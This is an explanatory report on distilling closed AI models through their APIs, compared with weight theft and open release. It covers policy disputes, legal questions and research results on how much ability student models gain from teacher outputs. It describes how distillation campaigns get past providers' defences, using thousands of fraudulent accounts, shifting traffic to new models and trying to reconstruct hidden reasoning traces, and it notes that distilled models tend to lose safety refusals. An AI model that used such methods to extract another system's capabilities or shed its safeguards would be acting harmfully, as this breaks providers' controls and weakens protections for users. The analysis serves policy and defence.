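# API distillation as a route of AI proliferation, compared with weight theft and open release

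## Three ways a closed model's abilities can spread

API distillation is the practice of training one AI model on answers collected from another, whose owner sells access to it but keeps the model itself secret. Even if no intruder or employee ever takes a copy of a company's model, a rival can become a customer, save the answers it receives, and use them to train its own model. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether this is theft or just learning if AI outputs carry no copyright.

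The question became a diplomatic issue in 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in April that foreign actors were using such campaigns to release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Much of the disagreement is about how closely these models actually match the American ones.

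### What customers receive and what stays hidden

A language model's weights are the numbers that determine its output. A 2024 report by RAND, an American policy research institute, defined them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and modify the model without asking the company that made it.

Training produces a model's weights, usually in stages. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has learned a lot about language and the world, but it tends to continue the user's text when the user wanted an answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the next stage, the developer collects example requests with good responses and adjusts the weights until the model produces similar responses. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself instead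 of copying example responses. A program or a second model scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to favor the kinds of attempts that scored well. Developers have relied on reinforcement learning to build models that work through a problem at length before answering. The text a model writes while doing this is called its reasoning trace.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive text back. Customers can also use the same model through chat apps and coding tools. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

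Developers of closed models also tend to hide the reasoning trace or show only a summary, partly because of concern about distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading AI developers set up, says in its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that traces are a prime target because they reflect how a model reaches its answer. The AI newsletter Interconnects, in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, suggests that concern about distillation is probably why Google quickly stopped showing users the traces of its Gemini models.

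Supervised fine-tuning needs good example responses, but humans don't have to write them. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report based on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, describes a small, typical case. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In this arrangement, o1 is called the teacher and Qwen the student. The researchers never needed o1's weights, and they could reuse the examples without paying OpenAI again. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

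Besides collecting the teacher's answers, a team can ask it to grade the student's attempts and use those grades as scores in the student's reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the Chinese developer DeepSeek using Claude, Anthropic's model, in this way. The team can also have the teacher write thousands of new tasks for the student to practise on. "API distillation" covers all of these, with or without the owner's permission, as long as the outputs come from a closed model through its API or products.

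### What distillation is and what resembles it

"Distillation" traditionally referred more narrowly to training the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible output, whereas ordinary training supplies only the correct one (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). If a teacher rates one next word at 60 percent and another at 30, the student learns more from those ratings than from the top word alone. Closed developers' APIs do not expose the full set of probabilities, so Interconnects concludes that distillation in this original sense is impossible through them, and that "synthetic data" (training text written by a model) is the better general name for what people now call distillation.

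Most distillation in the broad sense is uncontroversial because the developer owns the teacher model. AI companies routinely train smaller, cheaper versions of their flagship models this way. They can do it well because they have the teacher's weights and can train the student on the teacher's internal activity as well as its text. The Frontier Model Forum calls this authorised distillation, a term it also applies to distilling an openly released model whose licence permits it. Unauthorised distillation, which the Forum calls adversarial, typically relies on the teacher's outputs alone.

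Synthetic data is harder to separate from distillation. Interconnects calls it arguably the most useful tool researchers have for improving models from day to day, and observes that synthetic data from any model one does not own is arguably distillation. Much of this work is routine, as when a team pays for a closed model to clean up, sort or rephrase documents it already has, then trains on the result. The student model then learns mostly from the documents' content. A team that collects the teacher model's solutions to hard programming problems is trying to capture the teacher's skill. The difference is real but one of degree, and both kinds of traffic pass through the same API and can look much alike to the provider.

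Weight theft is easy to distinguish from API distillation. *VertMark* (2026), a paper on marking models so that their owners can recognise copies, describes both kinds of attacker. Someone who steals the weights has full access to the parameters and can prune the model (cut parts out), compress it or train it further. An attacker using the API can only send queries and train a substitute on the responses. Sokhansanj stresses that a distiller does not break into the developer's systems to download anything, and the teacher model remains a black box throughout. The phrase "model theft", common in Washington, therefore describes something that has not happened in these cases.

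### Permission, deception and scale

Distillation is widely accepted as a standard method. *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026) reports that even the joint advisory that three US security agencies issued against Chinese distillers in September 2026 calls it a "legitimate and useful technique". Kratsios has called its legitimate use a vital part of producing open models. Sokhansanj recounts Elon Musk's sworn testimony that his company xAI had done at least some distilling of OpenAI's models, and that AI companies generally do this to one another. Distillation is not in itself illegal, AsiaOne notes, and when American officials complained about it at talks in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended it by saying, correctly, that it is a standard development technique.

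The two sides dispute the conduct around distillation. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's do so unless the customer has permission. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy paper calling for targeted government intervention, distinguishes a "distillation attack" from legitimate use by the intent to extract capabilities in violation of the provider's terms. A commentary in War on the Rocks instead defines an attack by deception, where a firm lies to gain access to a competitor's product in order to copy it, and treats breaking a user agreement as usually a civil matter.

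These definitions can classify the same act differently. If an American start-up opens an account in its own name, pays its bills, and trains a competing chatbot on the answers, the IAPS definition counts this as an attack, while the other treats it as a contract dispute. Perhaps nobody would pursue that dispute, since Interconnects reports that no provider has acted against the smaller model builders who worried about such action in 2022 and 2023. Congress has not settled on a definition either. A House bill of October 2026 would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance against distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), the institute would first define the term and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that has helped the field advance.

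No court had ruled on the legality of distillation as of July 2026, according to *Allegations of AI distillation spark debate about IP theft* (Ruwitch, 2026). Sokhansanj finds most of the possible legal claims weak. Copyright protects AI-generated text only where a human contributed enough of the authorship. Patents fit poorly because a distiller copies no patented implementation. Trade secret law requires secrecy, but anyone with an account can obtain a model's ordinary outputs. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, violating terms of service does not generally breach it. Using a false identity to regain access after the developer has cut it off might well breach the act, so on this reading a distiller's legal risk comes mainly from fake accounts and very little from the training itself.

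The weakest step in that argument concerns hidden reasoning traces. Sokhansanj allows that the trade secret case would look different if distillers could obtain full traces, and sees no evidence that they do. Yet Anthropic had already accused Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, of trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces, and OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek. These accusations don't show that the attempts succeeded, and a reconstruction may differ a good deal from the original, but the point needs more than a sentence of discussion.

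Closed models also learned from other people's copyrighted writing. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) points out that on 1 September the US Department of Justice argued in court that such training is fair use, meaning that it needs no permission. Days later, American security agencies denounced Chinese companies for training on the outputs of American models. The charge of inconsistency weakens the argument that the training itself is theft, but it does much less damage to a complaint about forged identities.

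The scale of API distillation makes it a policy issue rather than a nuisance. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the campaigns it made public in February 2026. A request from such a campaign that Claude act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning can look harmless on its own, but not when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it.

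### Theft, open release and distillation compared

A closed model's abilities can reach other people in three main ways: someone steals the weights, the owner publishes them, or someone distils the model through its API.

| | Theft of weights | Open release | API distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient gets | The weights | The weights | Outputs: answers, grades, tasks, sometimes reasoning text |
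| Completeness | An exact copy | An exact copy | A partial imitation in a different model |
| Who receives it | The thief, and anyone the thief shares with | Anyone who can download it | Anyone who can get enough access, openly or through a reseller |
| Compute and skill needed | Skill to break in, then hardware to run the model | Hardware to run the model | A base model, computing power for training, and skill in choosing and filtering data |
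| Detection and interruption | Possible during the break-in, too late once a copy is out | Not applicable: the owner chooses to release | Possible while collection continues, though new accounts can replace banned ones |
| Reversal | Nobody can reliably recall the copies | Nobody can reliably recall the copies | The owner can close accounts but cannot retrieve outputs or the student |
| Safeguards | The owner's filters and account checks stay behind; trained-in refusals come along, but the holder can train them away | The same as for theft | The student has whatever safeguards its own developer builds |

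Theft and open release both give others the model's weights, so their columns in the table are much alike. RAND calls the weights an AI developer's "crown jewels" because they embody all its spending on data, algorithms and computing power. A thief gets the weights without that spending. RAND's report, as summarised in Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, identifies 38 ways to attack weights and sets out five levels of security against attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. These levels are meant to prevent theft, the table's first column, and even the highest would not stop a paying customer from saving the model's answers.

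Distillation gives a developer much less than weight theft or open release. Reuters reports, in the AsiaOne article, that it cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. According to Frontier Model Forum, the student's ability depends partly on how many outputs its developer can obtain and partly on the computing power available for training. Skill also matters, and Interconnects reports that researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. To build a model as good as the best current ones, a developer must also run reinforcement learning at scale. Most of the computing power for that goes into generating the student's own attempts, which a teacher's attempts cannot replace. This suggests that the organisations best placed to benefit from distilling a leading model already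 know how to train a good one. The barrier is lower for a group that wants one narrow skill and starts from somebody else's open-weight model, as the Shanghai researchers did.

Distillation differs from the other routes mainly in how much the owner can interfere. Weights can be stolen in one transfer, but a distiller has to keep querying the model. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) measures an attacker's resources by the total number of calls to the teacher and the number of different prompts available. An owner can try to limit the first by restricting how fast accounts may send requests. Owners can also look for suspicious patterns of use, and Anthropic says it detected a campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But this control is hard to maintain. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign,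 MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The US agencies' advice, reproduced in Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, includes subtly altering the responses sent to suspected distillers, so that an account can stay open while the data it collects becomes less useful.

Some safeguards operate outside the model, such as filters on requests and checks on who holds an account, and these stay with the owner in all three cases. Others are refusal behaviors trained into the weights. Someone who steals or downloads the weights gets these behaviors too, but can try to remove them with further training. A distilled model starts from different weights and learns from the examples its developer collected, few of which will be refusals. Anthropic therefore thinks illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep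 the original safeguards. That is plausible, but Anthropic sells a closed model and has a stake in the answer. Sokhansanj lists whether distillation transfers or strips safeguards among the questions a government testing body still ought to study.

One route can also follow another. Anthropic warns that if a company distils a closed model and then publishes the student model's weights, the abilities spread beyond any single government's control. They also reach people who never queried the original model.

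The vaguest entry in the table is "a partial imitation", and most of the argument depends on it. The term covers both a student model that closes a tenth of the gap to its teacher and one that closes nine tenths, so the first step is to establish how much ability transfers, skill by skill. Whether a company can keep its model's abilities secret while selling its answers, however well it protects the weights, depends on that amount. The amount also matters for open release. If rivals can learn a model's abilities through the API anyway, withholding the weights may protect less than its defenders suppose. But if distillation is slow and incomplete, and the owner can interrupt it, that may be a reason not to give everyone fast and complete access by releasing the weights.

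## What a student can learn from outputs alone

Distillation works because a student can acquire a model's knowledge without its weights. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, which named the method, observed that researchers tend to identify a model's knowledge with its learned parameters, and suggested treating it as a mapping from inputs to outputs instead. A second model with quite different weights can learn the same mapping from enough input-output pairs, and how fast it learns depends partly on how much of each output it receives.

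### Learning from probabilities

Hinton and colleagues worked mainly with classifiers, models that sort an input into one of a fixed set of categories. A classifier computes a raw score for each category, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the teacher's logit for category i, qᵢ is the resulting probability, and the sum runs over every category j. T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities, so that the small ones have more influence on the student. The student then adjusts its weights to minimise the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities and its own:

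L = −Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the student's probability for category i. L is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Ordinary training uses the same formula with qᵢ set to 1 for the correct category and 0 for all the others, which leaves out how the teacher rates the wrong answers. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a classifier is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but still far likelier to do that than to mistake it for a carrot.

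"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, the student, made 146. When the student was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities, it made 74. The performance gap recovered, which is the student's gain divided by the original gap between student and teacher, was 72/79, or 91%. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised 87% of the 3s in the test set, and 98.6% after the researchers adjusted it to answer "3" more often (they chose the size of the adjustment using the test set, which inflates the second figure). Its only information about 3s came from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher had assigned to pictures of other digits.

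A language model is a classifier whose categories are the tokens in its vocabulary, which are words or pieces of words. It makes a new prediction at every position in a text, so the same loss can be used to train a student at each one.

### Learning from sampled text

Suppose the text so far is "The doctor told the patient to", and the teacher gives the next words "rest", "wait" and "leave" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A student that can see all three minimises

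−[0.7 log p(rest) + 0.2 log p(wait) + 0.1 log p(leave)]

Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that this is a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ q log(q/p), which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they agree on every word. If the student's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.085, and the student can learn from this one example which way to move all three.

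A customer of a text-only API sees a single word. If that word is "rest", the loss shrinks to

−log p(rest)

which is the loss of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling closed models, describes fine-tuning on the teacher's text as the dominant approach for models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

If a student sees the teacher produce the word "rest" once, it can't tell whether the teacher would do so 70% or 99% of the time, or how likely "wait" and "leave" were. If the teacher's probabilities are 70% for "rest", 20% for "wait" and 10% for "leave", many samples will contain the words in roughly those proportions. The average loss over the sampled words then approaches the loss computed from the teacher's full distribution. This is why *On-Policy Distillation*, the AI company Thinking Machines' account of its training methods, calls sampled text an unbiased estimate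 of the teacher's distribution that leads to the same objective.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With 100 samples, the standard error on the share of "rest" is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 0.046, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.61 and 0.79. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 10,000 samples. Rare words are harder to estimate. A word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 100 samples. The digit classifier learned about 3s from small probabilities like this, which are the hardest to estimate by sampling.

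In practice, nobody asks the teacher for the same word 100 times at every position. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) describes an alternative, developed for shrinking translation models. For a prompt x and a complete answer y, the ideal loss is −Σ q(y|x) log p(y|x), summed over every possible answer, which is too many to compute. Kim and Rush kept only one high-scoring answer ŷ, leaving −log p(ŷ|x). Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality, even though in a German–English system that one answer held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability. The method probably works because a student pools evidence across many similar sentences and doesn't need a precise estimate for any one of them.

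Some APIs return probabilities for only the few top-ranked words. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Sparse Logit Sampling* that training naively on these gives a biased estimate. If the API in the example showed only "rest" and "wait", and the student rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, it would learn 0.78 and 0.22, with 0 for "leave", and repeating the query would not correct the error. Developers may withhold even these probabilities. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message that such probabilities are not supported with reasoning models.

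### What restricting the output protects

*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) tested how much protection hiding the probabilities gives. The teacher was a copy of Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model with 0.6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. Fine-tuning raised its score on the problems from 4.0% to 44.6%, and this improvement was the "private" skill. The student started from the original Qwen3-0.6B. The paper's measure, private capability recovered, is calculated in the same way as performance gap recovered.

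| What the student trained on | Maths score | Private skill recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia text, with no teacher | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| The teacher's top-ranked probabilities on maths questions | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| The teacher's full probabilities on maths questions | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| 2,000 answers written out by the teacher | 43.0% | 96.1% |

The 11.8% is barely distinguishable from the result with no teacher. Encyclopedia text presumably taught the student little arithmetic, so the test probably also measures something easier than maths, such as writing an answer in a form the grading program can read.

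The students in the middle rows of the table received probabilities only at positions within the questions, so their results don't show that text carries more information than probabilities. They could learn how the teacher would continue a question and perhaps how it would begin an answer, but they had no examples of it working through a calculation from one line to the next. A distiller who could request probabilities, add a word and repeat would collect the whole solution, and Nie and colleagues treat this access as equivalent to having the text. When they trained a student on both the written answers and some probabilities, it recovered 102.6%, which is full recovery within the variation between runs.

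The experiment also shows that matching a teacher's output distribution is different from gaining its skill. The student given full probabilities closed 99% of the KL divergence from its teacher but recovered little more than half the skill. The researchers measured the divergence on encyclopedia text, so it is only weak evidence of agreement on maths. In another run, a student trained on top-ranked probabilities for encyclopedia text moved further from the teacher's overall distribution but recovered 27.8% of the maths skill. It agreed with the teacher more often on the most likely word but distorted the rest of the distribution.

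KL divergence averages over every position, but most words in a solution don't decide whether it is right. In an example from Thinking Machines, a teacher scores a student's wrong solution word by word. It heavily penalizes a few words that start a mistaken line of thought, but not the wrong final answer, which follows predictably from what came before. A student can therefore match its teacher on nearly every word and still get the solution wrong. Small errors also compound, so a student that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete a 50-step solution without error only 36% of the time.

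I'm inclined to think the 96.1% doesn't carry over very far to a closed model like Claude, for several reasons related to the setup.

The teacher and student were both tiny models with the same size and starting weights, and the skill was narrow. The ranking of these output types also changed with the task. On short programming problems, written answers recovered 100%, top-ranked probabilities 46% and full probabilities 44%.

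Training on written answers worked far less well in a harder test. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to teach competition maths to a 4-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers raised the student's average score from 15.6% to 17.3%, closing about 4% of the gap to the teacher's 56.5%. Fine-tuning on long reasoning traces can do much better, but the same basic method has recovered 96% of a maths skill in one test and 4% in another, so no single percentage describes how much a student can learn from output text.

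### Four jobs for a teacher

The simplest use of a teacher is to demonstrate answers, and every example above except probability matching uses the teacher this way. A teacher can also grade attempts, write tasks and clean data.

Distillation from text alone has improved most in how the student's work is graded. In Hong and colleagues' method, the student attempts a problem eight times and the teacher answers it four times. The teacher compares the two sets and writes 4 to 12 weighted criteria, such as whether the solution factorises an expression correctly. It then checks every attempt against every criterion without being shown which model wrote it. An attempt that meets criteria worth 17 of 22 points scores 0.77, and reinforcement learning trains the student towards the highest-scoring attempts. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher, reached only through its API, the 4-billion-parameter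 student's score rose from 24.2% to 65.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

Most of that gain seems to have come from practising under a competent grader and did not depend on seeing how GPT-5.2 solves problems. When the teacher wrote its criteria from the question alone, the student still reached 60.8%. Criteria based on a single teacher answer produced only 47.1%, probably because they penalised valid solutions that used a different method.

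A teacher model can also write tasks for the student to practise on through reinforcement learning, which requires large numbers of problems. Anthropic lists generating tens of thousands of unique tasks as one of the two main aims of the distillers it caught. The student can train on these tasks without seeing the teacher's solutions, but the tasks still reflect the teacher's judgement about what makes a problem useful.

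Cleaning data, which means tidying and rephrasing existing documents, is the most routine of the four jobs. Interconnects describes this use of an API as a shortcut to more computing power, since the customer can pay as it goes without committing to a large cluster of chips. For a lab that has money but can't get enough chips, that may matter as much as the teacher's superior ability.

### The teacher's text and the student's own attempts

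Training on text that the teacher wrote is called off-policy, because the student's own behaviour (its "policy") did not produce the text. Thinking Machines compares it to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. A student trained only on good solutions gets little practice in recovering from a bad step. Song and Zheng cite an older result that if the student errs at a small rate ε on the teacher's path, its total error over T steps can grow in the worst case as εT², because the student can err at any of the T steps and one error can lead to errors at every later step.

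On-policy training uses the student's own attempts. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, had the student write an answer and then matched its probabilities to the teacher's at each word of that answer:

L = E[ D(q ‖ p) ], averaged over prompts x and answers y drawn from the student

D is the KL divergence at each position, averaged over the answer. The formula inside the brackets is the same as in classical distillation, and only the source of the text has changed. Across summarisation, translation and arithmetic, students trained this way gained 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as students trained with earlier distillation methods.

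This version needs the teacher's probabilities for words the student chose, which a text-only API does not supply. One substitute is to train a second model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and reward the student for fooling it. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and report that a 14-billion-parameter student became comparable to it on everyday chat requests. The small initial gap weakens this claim, since the student started at 50.0 on their scale and the teacher scored only 51.7. Their comparison with plain fine-tuning is more informative. The fine-tuned student shared more short phrases with GPT-5-Chat but received lower marks, and it gained little or got worse on unfamiliar sets of requests. In Hong and colleagues' tests on competition maths, rewarding the student for fooling a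 second model added about 3 points on the AIME, while grading by criteria added about 41.

Grading can even work better than access to the teacher's probabilities. With the 30-billion-parameter teacher, criteria written from text alone closed 74.1% of the gap, while matching the teacher's probabilities on the student's attempts closed 42.1%. Hong and colleagues tested how well each signal picked a correct attempt over an incorrect one, where guessing scores 0.50. The criteria scored 0.90 and the probabilities 0.35, which means the teacher more often gave the incorrect attempt the higher probability. Probabilities can still be a useful signal in other cases. Thinking Machines reports that the Qwen team used them to raise a student to 74.4% on the same AIME test in 1,800 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920.

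On-policy training requires computing power to run the student, as those GPU-hours show. Each update to the student's weights makes its previous attempts slightly out of date, so it has to keep producing new ones throughout training. The total cost may still be lower than for off-policy training. Thinking Machines estimates a 9- to 30-fold saving over fine-tuning on enough teacher text to reach the same score, but its method requires access to the teacher's probabilities. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds that leading developers now use this kind of training mostly to merge several specialised versions of their own model into one. An outsider using a closed API has to rely on grades for whole answers, and pay for the teacher's grading as well as the chips that run the student.

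## Experiments on copying general ability

The tests in which students recovered 96% and 4% of a skill were both in mathematics. A general-purpose model can also write software, recall facts, answer science questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Since 2023, researchers have been measuring how much of this wider ability a student picks up from a stronger model's text, and they often report the result as performance gap recovered.

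### Reading the percentage

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. For distillation, let S be the student's score before training, S′ its score afterwards, and T the teacher's score on the same test:

performance gap recovered = (S′ − S) / (T − S)

The success of distillation can be measured as the share of the initial gap between student and teacher that training closes. A student that starts at 20%, learns from a teacher scoring 31% and finishes at 27% has recovered 7 of the 11 points, or 64%. If it finishes at 15%, the figure is −45%, because it has lost 5 points. Both results come from a 2023 experiment with ChatGPT, described below, in which the same student learned from two different sets of answers. Some papers call this ratio gap recovery, while *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*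 (2026) calls it distillation effectiveness.

The percentage of the gap recovered depends heavily on the test. Chaganti (2026), in *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, distilled an 8-billion-parameter model into a 0.6-billion-parameter one that summarises and labels news articles. The student recovered 58% of the gap in summary quality, but this average includes 92% for length and only 12% for faithfulness to the article. The percentage is also unstable when the student and teacher start with similar scores. If they start 2 points apart, a 1-point fluctuation in the student's score changes the result by 50 percentage points.

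It depends on the starting student too. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, trained a student on a single maths problem, over and over, and it recovered 69% of the gap to its teacher across three maths tests. That sounds as though one question can carry most of a model's ability. But the teacher was a further-trained model of the same family and size, 1.5 billion parameters, and the gap works out at only about 13 points. Most of what the student could do at the end, it could do at the start. (An API customer couldn't use this method on a text-only API anyway, because it needs the teacher's probabilities.)

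In ordinary distillation, the ratio can also exceed 100%, because a student with abilities of its own can outperform its teacher. Burns and colleagues devised their version of the ratio for weak models teaching strong ones, so their 0% is the teacher's score and their 100% is the strong student's score when it trains on correct answers. On language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half of that gap, so it finished well above its teacher.

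### The 2023 case against imitation

In early 2023 several groups trained small open-weight models on ChatGPT's output. One group reported that its model, Vicuna, had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon lose their advantage. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested that conclusion.

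"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" describes fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of text. The researchers collected this text without querying OpenAI's models, using ChatGPT conversations and answers that were already online, including about 50,000 dialogues from a sharing site. Crowd workers, who didn't know which model had written which reply, rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

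The students did much worse on tests with right answers. On general knowledge, trivia and programming, they scored no higher than the base models they started from, and extra training data didn't help. They had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before training and 81% afterwards, while a second reply from ChatGPT did so 83% of the time. In one example, a student explained a machine-learning algorithm with the same overview and list of differences as ChatGPT, but got the content completely wrong.

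Training on a narrow task worked better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 trivia questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and trained separate student models on them. ChatGPT itself scored 31 on the test.

| Student | Score before | After broad conversations | After targeted trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 (−50% recovered) | 22 (36%) |
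| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 (−45%) | 27 (64%) |

Gudibande and colleagues blamed the base models. They argued that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in the first stage of training, from perhaps a thousand times more text than their imitation data contained, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to use what it already knows. If the teacher's answers contain facts that the student lacks, the student may learn to guess confidently. The strongest evidence for this explanation is that scores rose steadily with larger base models but not with more imitation data.

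The argument has held up fairly well, though the trivia scores are weaker evidence than they appear. The test required an exact match with a short answer, so a student model trained on chatty conversations could lose the point even when its answer was correct. Training on 6,000 examples of short answers would fix that without teaching it many new facts. The study also tested only imitation, and acknowledged that using the closed model as a source of feedback for reinforcement learning might work better.

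### What reasoning traces changed

Two years later, teachers that wrote out long reasoning traces gave very different results. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in the proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, used fewer than a thousand examples. According to an earlier version, *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), the researchers collected one solution from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, to each of the 920 AIME problems set from 1983 to 2023. They then trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on all the solutions, including the 15% or so that were wrong.

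The student's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.8% to 61.2%, and on the 2025 AIME from 8.3% to 50.0%. Its score also rose from 34.9% to 60.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, although the training data contained only mathematics. Other teams had trained three models from the same base by reinforcement learning alone, using 8,000 to 57,000 problems. Those models scored between 27.3% and 50.6% on the 2024 AIME.

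Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to a change in how the student works through a problem. The base model tends to follow numbered steps, while the distilled one writes "wait" and "alternatively", goes back over earlier steps and tries other methods. When the researchers blocked a list of such words, the student's accuracy fell but remained comparable, and it still changed course in other ways. As in 2023, the student is copying its teacher's style. Copying ChatGPT's lists changes only the layout of the same facts, but copying R1's habit of rechecking affects the answer by giving the student a chance to catch its own mistakes.

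This result fits the base-model argument better than it first appears to. Before distillation, the Qwen model already solved 46.9% of the 2024 AIME problems when given eight attempts at each, so it had much of the necessary mathematical knowledge but used it unreliably. The distilled student solved 82.7% in eight attempts, which leaves open whether it had learned anything beyond reliability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that one of DeepSeek's distilled students could solve problems its base model could not, and attributed this to new reasoning patterns. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) tried to separate the effects of reasoning patterns and knowledge by comparing a 1.5-billion-parameter base model with two students. One was trained on 800,000 R1 responses, and the other was trained to reason in a similar way using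 only knowledge the base model already had. The reasoning patterns alone made the second student right more often, but widening the range of problems it could solve in many attempts required new knowledge.

Training on more data improves the results. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1.2 million examples with reasoning traces, and its average over twelve tests in maths, programming and science rose from 24.0% to 55.3%. Its score fell slightly on one of the twelve, from 12.7% to 10.2%. That test used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems across many fields. Both scores are so low that the test may have been too hard to register an improvement, but a small model's lack of knowledge should also show on a test of this kind.

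### Students that get worse

Training on a better model's reasoning can also lower a student's score. Much of the research on this concerns the "capacity gap", the idea that a small student learns less from a very strong teacher than from a moderately strong one. If this were generally true, leading closed models would be poor teachers for small students.

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated earlier capacity-gap experiments and added a missing comparison, the student's score before distillation. The students were Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, and they learned from about 5,000 worked maths solutions. In most cases their scores fell, so the earlier work had been ranking teachers by how small the drop was. One published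 remedy, mixing solutions from two teachers, seemed to work largely because its settings updated the student's weights a tenth as often.

The researchers suggest that these students were already good at maths and that fine-tuning overwrote some of what they knew. The researchers therefore switched to 15 puzzle-like tasks, such as sorting words or completing sequences of brackets, on which the teachers led the students by more than 30 points on average. Distillation from teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters now helped consistently on 11 of the 15 tasks, and eight of those 11 showed signs of a capacity gap. When the researchers compared a teacher that reasons briefly with one that reasons at length, only two of ten tasks showed signs of a gap.

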